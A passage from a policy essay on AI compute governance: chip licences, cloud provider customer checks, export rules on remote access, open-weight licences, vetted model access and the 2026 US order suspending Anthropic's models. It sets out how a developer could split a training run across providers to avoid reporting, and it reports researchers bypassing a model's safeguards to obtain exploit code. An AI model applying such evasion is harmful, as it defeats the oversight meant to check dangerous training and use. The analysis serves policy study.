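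Even an honest design would give whoever issues the licences a lot of power. If the US government alone renewed them, it could threaten to stop an ally's data centres during a trade dispute. Nvidia's insistence that its chips have no kill switch suggests that its customers worry about this. A buyer might choose a slower Chinese chip that the US government could not turn off.

Proponents answer that the realistic alternative for many buyers is a ban. CNAS suggests that the government promise chipmakers access to certain export markets if they build in the security features. A company that could not otherwise buy advanced chips would probably accept a licence to get them. But a company in Germany or Japan, which can already buy them freely, would take on the new risk and gain nothing, so it would have reason to resist unless every leading chipmaker adopted the same system. CNAS thinks that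 is achievable because a small number of allied countries control the supply chain for the most advanced chips.

Blocs of countries could also share control. Aarne and Petrie describe a device with two security processors, each designed and made by a different bloc, that would lock if the processors' outputs did not match. If one bloc used a back door in its own processor, the other would notice the mismatch. Aarne and Petrie expect this design to raise the cost, perhaps from 5% to 10% of the device's price. But either bloc could also shut the device down on purpose by causing a mismatch.

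Aarne and Petrie consider requiring several approvers or a large majority to consent to changes to the rules, with a set of basic rules to fall back on. Licence renewal could work similarly. If any three of five governments could renew a licence, no government acting alone could stop the chips or keep a rule-breaker's chips running. If all five had to agree, any one of them could stop the chips by refusing to renew. Rival governments would have to settle such an arrangement by treaty before anyone built the chips.

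### Chips that are already in use

These designs do little about chips already sold. Manufacturers could add some functions through a firmware update, but they cannot add a new security module to a finished chip. An owner who wanted to avoid the licence requirement would also refuse the update.

Older AI chips' share of the world's compute would shrink to about 9% within two years of licences becoming standard, if total compute kept growing at its recent pace. Aarne and Petrie propose registering these chips and exempting most consumer graphics cards. They accept that some people would still get small amounts of unregistered compute, but expect the system to cover the most powerful models, which they consider the most dangerous.

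But the share of old chips would fall only because the total had grown. Those that hadn't worn out would still work, and better algorithms would let their owners do more with them. CNAS makes the same point about export controls, since reaching a given dangerous ability takes less hardware over time. Unlicensed chips might therefore be enough to repeat what frontier developers had achieved a few years earlier.

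## Cloud providers checking their customers

A cloud provider can stop a customer's work without an on-chip licence, because it owns the chips and can close the account. It also bills the customer regularly, sees how many chips the customer is using, and can suspend the service while it asks questions. A chipmaker hears what the buyer says at the time of sale, but usually little after that.

These advantages apply only to rented machines. Google, Meta and SpaceX train models in their own data centres, so a rule about cloud customers would cover OpenAI and Anthropic but miss some of their largest rivals, unless it treated a company's own AI division as a customer.

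### Know-your-customer proposals

Banks have to verify who their customers are and report suspicious transactions. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require similar checks from companies that rent out compute. The checks would apply above a compute threshold, which the government would adjust over time and set high enough to exempt developers who do not work on frontier AI. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim thought this would be a more precise and flexible way to control frontier development. They also wanted other countries to adopt matching rules, because customers could otherwise avoid the checks by renting compute abroad.

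*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes that cloud providers protect the models and machines in their data centres, keep records for the government, verify what customers are doing, and act against those who break the rules. Records alone would let officials learn that someone had carried out a large training run. A provider that also verified customers' activity and enforced the rules could pause a run until an outside evaluator had tested the model, which would make access to compute depend on safety.

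### The American rule proposed in 2024

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department published draft record-keeping rules, BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer. At the time, providers had no common standard for this and normally asked for an email address and a means of payment.

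A provider would also have had to report any deal with a foreign customer that "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model that might help with cyberattacks. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, the duty would have applied if the provider knew about the training or knew it was highly probable, so a provider could not have avoided the duty by deliberately not looking. The report would have given the customer's name, address, contact details, internet addresses and source of payment, and stated that a training run existed, but it would not have had to include any safety test results.

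The proposal would have made access conditional in two ways. American cloud providers would have had to stop foreign resellers from offering their services unless the resellers checked their own customers and reported large training runs. If Commerce found a pattern of cyberattacks, it could also have ordered providers to close or restrict the accounts of a particular foreign customer or of customers from a particular country.

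The Commerce Department estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The lower figure included only a core group of cloud providers. The upper figure added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although the department acknowledged that most of them probably did not resell cloud services.

Microsoft asked the Commerce Department to drop what it called "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*, 2024). The think tank ITIF supported the aim but expected the measures to be ineffective (*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, 2024). Some earlier commenters had predicted that skilled attackers would get around identity checks and that honest foreign customers would move to non-American providers. Feldgoise and Dohmen,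 of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported the identity checks but advised BIS to delay the monitoring of AI training until allies had agreed to similar rules.

That advice makes sense for a provider in a competitive market. An identity check takes an honest customer a few minutes, but a customer might rent elsewhere if the provider would report a secret training run to the US government.

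The rule never took effect. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists it as proposed and not enacted. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which contained the instruction behind the AI training reports. The identity checks are based on an older order that Trump issued on the last full day of his first term, so a future Commerce Department could still finish the part of the rule that requires them.

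### Renting chips that China may not buy

For years Chinese companies could legally rent American chips that they were not allowed to buy. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) describes how data centres in South-East Asia and the Middle East built businesses on this advice. They bought the chips lawfully and sold remote access to customers in China.

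IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from a Washington think tank, cites reports that Chinese companies could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would raise China's total access to advanced AI compute by about 60%. That implies about 1.1 million H100 equivalents from other sources. The rented total is nearly five times the central estimate for chips smuggled into China in 2024. It is uncertain because it comes from press and analysts' reports, not providers' records, but there is other evidence of the practice. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres.

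The licence requirement BIS introduced in November 2026 restricts this trade by regulating the chips instead of the rental service. Morrison Foerster reports that it applies to data centres that supply such customers with more than 12 million TPP. That equals about 760 H100s, which would need more than ten years at 40% of full speed to reach 10²⁶ operations, so the rule applies to customers far below the frontier.

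An operator that buys the chips for one purpose and later wants to rent them to a Chinese company also needs a licence for the change of use. Linked data centres count as a single data centre. Operators that already had such customers have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions.

Recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for a social media feed, are exempt because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. But a company that runs a video app may train recommendation systems and language models on the same kind of chips, so the cloud operator has to know which the company is training.

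Congress is considering giving BIS broader powers. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). According to Baker McKenzie, the bill would let BIS control remote access to an item if its use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. An earlier version stalled in the Senate in 2024, and the new one was still awaiting a Senate vote in late July 2026.

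Senator McCormick's office (2025) justified the Senate version by arguing that BIS had "no authority to require a license" when someone used American chips remotely. The November rule partly solves this problem, but BIS describes it as a restriction on overseas data centres. A chip that stays in the United States is never exported, so the rule appears not to cover renting it to a Chinese company. The bill would cover such rentals and give BIS a firmer legal basis if a data centre challenged the rule in court.

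The two versions differ in what counts as remote access. The Senate version covers only rented machines on which customers run their own software. IAPS warns that a customer could avoid it by using a managed service, where the provider also supplies the training software. The House version is much broader and appears to include finished applications, so it might also let BIS restrict access to AI models.

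The Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June 2026, would require less of providers. It would let them report suspected misuse to Commerce voluntarily, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026). Voluntary reporting of nanomaterials drew a poor response, which is a reason to expect little from this bill, especially since cloud companies would be reporting paying customers. All these measures concern who uses the chips, and none requires a test of the model.

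### What a provider can see

A provider can learn a good deal without opening a customer's files. It knows which chips the customer rented, how many and for how long, because it charges for them. That gives an upper limit on the computation. For example, 8,000 H100s running for 60 days could perform at most

8,000 × 10¹⁵ × 60 × 86,400 ≈ 4 × 10²⁵ operations.

At a more realistic 40% of full speed, the total would be about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. Using less precise numbers can roughly double an H100's speed, but even then the provider could be sure the customer had not reached 10²⁶ on its machines.

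The provider can also make a reasonable guess at what type of work a customer is doing. In ordinary training, thousands of chips run at a steady high load for weeks and constantly exchange data with each other. The load on a service that answers the public's questions rises and falls through the day, and the service exchanges more data with the outside world. Heim and colleagues argue that such information, most of which providers already have, can show whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and how much compute the customer has used.

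Training a model is now harder to distinguish from running one for the public. Developers do much of their training by having a model attempt problems, scoring its answers and adjusting it. Most of the computing in that process goes to generating text, so it can resemble a public service. A customer who wanted to hide a training run could also add artificial traffic, though this would waste some of the compute it had paid for.

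The provider could not learn the purpose of a run from any of these measurements. A model that designs medicines and one that designs toxins might use the same chips for the same time and exchange the same amount of data. The provider also cannot see whether the developer tested the model, how it scored, or whether its safeguards work. It could look inside the customer's files, but weights and training data are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and newer chips can keep them encrypted even while in use.

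To enforce a safety rule, a cloud provider could use its own meters to show that a run was large enough for the rule to apply, but it would need an outside evaluator to establish whether the developer had complied.

### A training run split among four providers

Suppose a law requires a provider to report any customer that uses 10²⁶ operations to train a model. A developer wants to avoid the report, so it rents 5,000 H100s from each of four providers for 145 days. The 20,000 chips together reach the threshold, but each provider sees only about a quarter of it, 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

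The four groups of chips have to stay synchronized, and the traffic between them might reveal the training run. If the model has 500 billion adjustable numbers and each takes two bytes, one full update is a terabyte. Sending an update every ten seconds would take a connection of 800 gigabits a second from each site, which a provider would probably notice and might have to install specially. But in 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind described a method, DiLoCo, in which groups of chips work separately for about 500 steps before they exchange updates. With ten-second steps, that would be one terabyte every 83 minutes, or an average of 1.6 gigabits a second. A large cloud customer could easily have that much traffic for other reasons.

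Each provider would still notice a big customer. At $2 per chip per hour, 5,000 chips would cost about $35 million over the 145 days, enough for a salesperson to ask what the customer was doing. But none of the four providers would know that the customer was also renting chips from the other three. DNA suppliers have the same problem when a buyer splits an order among several firms.

A government could find the run if providers reported smaller customers and officials added up the reports. With a reporting threshold of 10²⁵ operations, all four providers would have to report, and the developer would need to split the run among at least eleven providers to stay below the threshold at each. The developer could also open accounts through shell companies, so officials would have to know who owned each customer. The November export rule already expects data centres to look into direct and indirect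 ownership, but only for ties to China and other restricted countries.

The wording of a rule can also leave out split training runs. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, Executive Order 14110 counted a model as potentially useful for cyberattacks only if its developer used more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster in a single data centre. A run divided among four sites would not have met that definition, however large it was.

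### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

In September 2025 Microsoft stopped providing some cloud services to a unit of the Israeli military. The case shows a large provider enforcing its terms against an important customer, although the terms concerned surveillance rather than AI safety.

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft does not allow customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. It had announced in May that a review had found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms.

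Microsoft opened a second review with the help of outside lawyers. The reviewers examined Microsoft's own business records, including financial documents and internal messages, but not the customer's files. They found support for parts of the newspaper's account, such as the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for the unit.

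Journalists, not Microsoft, found the breach, working from leaked documents and interviews. But once Microsoft knew what to look for, it could confirm parts of the report from its own records. A provider that checked only its billing records would have seen a government customer storing a very large amount of data, which is not suspicious in itself.

The cut-off also came seven weeks after the first article. According to The Guardian, the unit had moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre within days of publication, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft could end its part in the surveillance, but it could not recover the data or stop a competitor from taking the business. An AI developer that suspected an investigation could likewise copy its model weights to another provider before the first closed its account.

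### Providers that invest in their customers

The largest cloud companies would lose a lot of money by cutting off the developers they would have to police. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In January 2026 Microsoft disclosed that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion in outstanding commercial contracts, or roughly $280 billion. In February 2026 Amazon, already a major investor in Anthropic, agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI expanded its contract with Amazon's cloud by $100 billion over eight years. Google owns part of Anthropic, rents chips to it and sells a competing model.

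A cloud provider that owns shares in a developer may lose more on those shares than in rental profit if it cuts the developer off. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider makes $2 billion a year in profit from renting compute to a developer. The developer is worth $500 billion, and the provider owns 10% of it. If cutting off the developer for a year reduced its value by a tenth, the provider would lose $5 billion on its shares as well as the $2 billion in profit.

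A large enough penalty could outweigh that loss. Violations of the 2024 proposal would have fallen under a sanctions law whose maximum civil fine is twice the value of the transaction, or $20 billion on a $10 billion contract. A provider that would lose $7 billion by enforcing the rule would still do better to enforce it if it thought the chance of paying the full fine was above 35%. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, however, so a provider might reasonably expect to pay much less.

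A provider's interests could also make it too strict. Google might benefit if a rival that rented its chips had to stop training for a month, and the rival would have reason to doubt any safety breach that Google reported. A safer arrangement would have providers supply the usage records and a regulator decide whether to end the service. The 2024 proposal would have divided the work roughly this way, with Commerce deciding when to restrict a foreign customer's account.

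### Why a joint refusal may be illegal

A provider that imposes a safety condition alone loses the customer to a competitor. The large providers could prevent this by all agreeing on the same condition, but in the United States that agreement might break the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially wary of competitors who jointly refuse to deal with someone.

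In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against the Fashion Originators' Guild, whose members refused to sell dresses to shops that also stocked copies of their designs. The guild argued that it was fighting design piracy, but the court held that this did not justify the boycott. Safety has not been a reliable defence either. In 1978 the court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, though the society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public.

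A shared safety rule would not automatically be illegal. Courts accept many industry standards after weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Members of the DNA suppliers' consortium have agreed since 2009 to refuse certain orders, apparently without a legal challenge. The cloud companies would be in a weaker position because they sell their own AI models or hold shares in companies that sell them. A developer they shut out could argue that safety was a pretext, and if it won, it could collect three times its losses.

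European Union law similarly prohibits agreements that restrict competition, with fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. It allows an exception if the agreement brings benefits that consumers share, restricts no more than necessary and does not eliminate competition. Cloud providers could try to meet these conditions with a narrow rule, such as requiring an independent evaluation of the most powerful models, but they would have to judge for themselves whether the rule qualified.

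Each provider can usually set its own safety terms and refuse customers who reject them, as long as it decides independently. An outside body could publish a template contract for providers to adopt separately. Antitrust risk arises when providers promise one another to adopt it or agree on which customers to drop.

The US government can give companies more protection against antitrust claims. The Justice Department can review a plan in advance and state whether it intends to sue, but that does not prevent private lawsuits. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets companies make voluntary agreements under government supervision to meet a threat to national defence, and gives them a legal defence against antitrust claims for actions taken under those agreements. The government used this power during COVID-19 to coordinate medical supplies. To use it for AI, officials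 would have to show that untested models posed a comparable threat, and the Attorney General would have to find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could achieve the purpose.

Congress could also write a specific exemption that lets cloud providers compare customers to find training runs split across providers. In 2015 it passed a similar exemption that let companies share information about cyber threats.

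With a direct legal duty, the providers would not need to agree with each other. The November export rule already requires competing data centres to turn away the same Chinese customers unless they have a licence. Under a safety rule in the same form, each provider would likewise be following a government requirement, so a rejected developer would have a dispute with the regulator instead of a boycott claim against the providers.

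## Model weights: licence terms, vetted access and government orders

A developer decides who can use its model, much as a cloud provider decides who can rent its chips. It can publish the weights under a licence, or keep them on a server and choose its customers. In June 2026 the US government overruled one developer's decision when it used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market.

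### What open-weight licences forbid

Meta's licence for its Llama models lets almost anyone use, alter and redistribute them for free. Users must accept a policy that forbids many uses, including fraud, developing illegal weapons, running critical infrastructure, espionage and military work. Another clause protects Meta's business by requiring any company that already had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model to ask for separate permission.

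Researchers proposed Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs, in 2018. The developers of BLOOM, a language model, and Stable Diffusion, an image generator, adopted versions of them in 2022. The Stable Diffusion licence forbids using the model to exploit children, spread false information in order to harm people, give medical advice, or make decisions that damage someone's legal rights. Daniel McDuff and colleagues, in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024), counted about 40,000 software and model repositories with such licences by the end of 2023.

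These terms govern how people use the model but do not require developers who retrain Llama to test the new version for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

### How the terms pass to altered models

People who download a model often retrain it and publish the result, and others then build applications on the retrained model. A licence restriction reaches these later users only if each person who shares the model passes it on. A Responsible AI Licence (RAIL) requires anyone who shares the model or a derivative to impose the same use restrictions on the next user. Derivatives include new models trained to imitate the original's answers. Meta requires redistributors to include a copy of its licence and to start the name of any derived model with "Llama".

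Many developers ignore these duties. James Jewitt and colleagues, in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), traced licences across 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of cases where a project used a model, the project's developers had dropped restrictive clauses by relicensing the work on more permissive terms. Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg, in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), found the same shift towards permissive licences among models, often in breach of the original terms.

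Neither study measured misuse. A developer who picks the wrong licence from a menu may be building something harmless. But the next person to use that developer's model may never learn of the original restrictions, and could reasonably deny having agreed to them.

Even users who agreed to the terms face little risk if they break them. The legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), doubted that courts would enforce many of these terms, partly because copyright may not protect model weights. They found that people regularly broke the terms, but no developer had gone to court for damages or an injunction. Some developers had suspended accounts, which works only for hosted models.

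### The Llama leak and the Chinese military chatbot

In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model only to researchers who applied and agreed not to use it commercially. Within about a week someone had posted the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the model was already circulating. In July Meta released Llama 2 to the public under a broader licence.

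In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had used a Llama 2 model to build ChatBIT, a military chatbot for processing intelligence and helping with operational decisions. Some of the researchers worked at the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. Meta replied that any use by the Chinese military broke its policy, and that one outdated American model mattered little compared with China's own spending on AI.

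Meta could have terminated the licence, which would have obliged the researchers to delete their copies, but it had no way to make them do so. A few days after the report, Meta announced that American defence agencies and contractors such as Lockheed Martin could use Llama for national security, which loosened the ban on military use for the United States without making it more effective against China.

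In the model from the first section, a downloader will obey the rules only if doing so costs no more than pF, the chance of getting caught times the fine. For a Chinese military institute, both the chance and the fine were close to zero. Meta learned of ChatBIT only because its makers published a paper. Licences can still influence large Western companies, whose lawyers read them, but they do little about someone who intends harm. Anyone who has downloaded a model can also remove its safeguards.

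### How customers qualify for vetted access

When a developer hosts its own model, it can require customers to identify themselves before they use it. Since April 2025 OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves with a government identity document before using some of its advanced models. Each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it harder to open many accounts.

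OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, adds checks for people who do security work, because a program's owner and a thief can use the same words to ask for help finding a flaw in it. Individuals verify their identity, and companies apply on behalf of their staff. Approved users get fewer refusals, but they still may not steal data, deploy malware or test systems without permission, and OpenAI continues to monitor their requests automatically.

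Anthropic itself chose the first outside users of its Mythos model. In April 2026 it invited about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, into Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the two versions of the company's next model. Fable 5, released on 9 June, had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive work. By November, organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply to use its successor, Mythos 5.2.

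As the two versions show, Anthropic restricts the model for customers it knows little about and can relax those restrictions for customers it has vetted.

### How developers watch hosted models

A cloud provider mostly sees how heavily its chips are used. A company that hosts its own model can also see what customers type and what the model answers, so it can check directly for many kinds of misuse.

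Fable 5 has classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block harmful requests about hacking. Anthropic set them to block many requests that are probably innocent, so that an attacker who gets around the outermost blocks still finds only routine material. Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days to analyse past use for suspicious patterns, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which acknowledges that the policy has damaged its goodwill with customers.

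Outsiders have got around such checks by posing as legitimate users. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group had gained unauthorised access to the first Mythos model through the systems of one of Anthropic's contractors, and Anthropic said it was investigating. Two months earlier Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, its family of models, and of using the answers to improve their own models. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, few enough to pass as ordinary customers, and closing them could not recover the answers already collected.

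Developers sometimes turn away customers even when it costs them revenue. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic, which he heads, had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. In August 2025 Anthropic also withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing models. The first decision was about security and the second largely about competition, and Anthropic did not ask in either case whether the customer was developing AI safely.

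### From export controls on weights to early government access

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which mainly concerned chips, also contained the first American export control on model weights. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for published weights and for companies from allied countries. The Trump administration never enforced the control, and the Bureau of Industry and Security formally removed it in November 2026.

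By then the government had found other ways to influence who could use a model. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom officials would help choose.

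The order did not allow this section of it to be read as authority to require a licence for developing or releasing a model. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed such a requirement on Anthropic under a different law.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic received the letter three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

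Commerce acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had used certain prompts to make the model find several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws, and every model it tried could write the exploit code.

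Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the list of flaws does not establish how dangerous the bypass was. Officials may have worried more about what else the method might make possible than about those flaws. But if Anthropic's tests were right, the order did not stop anyone from getting the ability that had prompted it, because people could download Kimi K2.7 throughout.

The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that even the Diffusion Rule had covered only weights, whereas the letter treated the model itself, and remote access to it, as subject to export control. Treating remote access this way contradicted the advice that had let overseas data centres rent chips to Chinese companies. The paper also notes that Congress was still debating a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, though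 the letter appeared to rely on that power already. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes private letters of this kind as a routine tool for stopping sales to particular buyers in China. A letter covering every foreigner was unprecedented. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

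### What restored access

Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. In the letter allowing this, which Fortune (2026) quoted, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government on the risks had "yielded significant progress". Anthropic described the trusted partners as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day, 19 days after losing it.

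Anthropic says it had since trained a new classifier that blocked the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The company had also made four commitments:

- It would give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with staff to help test them.
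- It would quickly report serious bypasses and patterns of misuse.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would work towards a shared voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Some of this built on work already under way, and Anthropic did not say which parts the government had insisted on. eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* cites a Reuters report that officials wanted assurance that nobody would use the model to harm American citizens, which no developer could fully guarantee.

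This is the closest the US government has come to making access to an AI model depend on safety work. Commerce withheld permission, Anthropic strengthened a safeguard, a government body tested it, and the model became available again. The pressure worked quickly because Anthropic could not sell its best product until Commerce was satisfied. But there was no published standard, deadline or right of appeal, which left little for other developers to learn from.

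On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it shared their names with officials. It released the model more widely after Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved this, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reaches the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

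Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that in mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether developers could share them with foreign governments.

### The dispute with the Defense Department

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had tried to hold the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to conditions on its use of Claude. The department had used Claude since 2024 and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The agreement's terms forbade using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans.

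That autumn the Department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that current models were too unreliable for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human, and that the law had not caught up with what AI surveillance could do. For example, agencies can legally buy records of Americans' movements without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of each person's life.

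On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he threatened either to declare the company a risk to the military supply chain or to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called the threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as dangerous and the other as essential, and Anthropic refused.

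On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. A formal designation followed in March. The Department then ordered staff to remove the products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

### Conditions that the supplier could not check

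Anthropic could not have enforced either restriction. The court found that they were purely contractual and that Anthropic could not see how the Department used its model. The military version of Claude gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the software could not block requests. Although Claude was a closed model, Anthropic had little more control over how the Department used it than Meta has over how people use Llama after downloading it.

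The Department also had alternatives to Anthropic. Hegseth told the company that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems the day after the government moved against Anthropic. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, though it accepted the Department's wording about lawful purposes.

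In the first section's model, then, both p and V − A were small, and the Department had little reason to accept even a light restriction. It fought hard over terms nobody could police, which suggests that it cared about the principle, or about how a breach would look if it became public. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argued in a statement that a supplier embedded in military systems should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations". On this view, elected leaders should set the limits of war, and a company that dislikes them can decline the work.

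Anthropic offered to leave and to help the Department change suppliers, but the government also tried to cut it off from other customers. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, at least ten times the maximum value of the contract. In the first section's model, a supplier who enforces its terms loses one buyer, but a supplier facing a government may lose many more.

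The courts have disagreed about whether the punishment was legal. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that officials had dropped their claim that the company had secret access to its models after delivering them. She struck down one designation and blocked both the wider federal ban and the order to contractors. She accepted, however, that the Department could choose its own suppliers.

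In September a Washington appeals court voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under another law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down in the middle of an operation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed similar rulings before.

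Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that if the decision stands, a company that sells to the American military will find it risky to insist on safety terms (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

### How long a closed model stays ahead

Someone who cannot get a closed model, or dislikes its conditions, can download an open one. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

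For most businesses, a model that is three months out of date is a good substitute for the latest one, so they would not accept a burdensome condition to get the newer model. The delay matters more in cybersecurity. If vetted defenders get a powerful model six months before anyone can download an equally capable one, they have six months to repair the flaws it finds. The conditions on Mythos could therefore be worthwhile even though their effect is temporary.

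Government review uses up some of that time. The 30 days in the June order would take up about a third of a three-month lead, though defenders would lose less if officials let them start work during the review. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that restricting American models could slow innovation at home and help Chinese rivals sell their models abroad. Foreign companies that lost access to Fable 5 overnight had a good reason to keep a Chinese model as a backup.

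These gaps are averages over many tests and compare only models that the public can use. Developers also have stronger models that they have not released, so the leading laboratories are further ahead than the published figures show.

### The case for open release

Supporters of open weights argue that users have more control over a downloaded model than a hosted one. A hospital can run it without sending patients' records to another company, researchers can examine its inner workings, and a small country can adapt it to its own language without asking permission. The US government could not have cut off access to it by sending a letter on a Friday evening.

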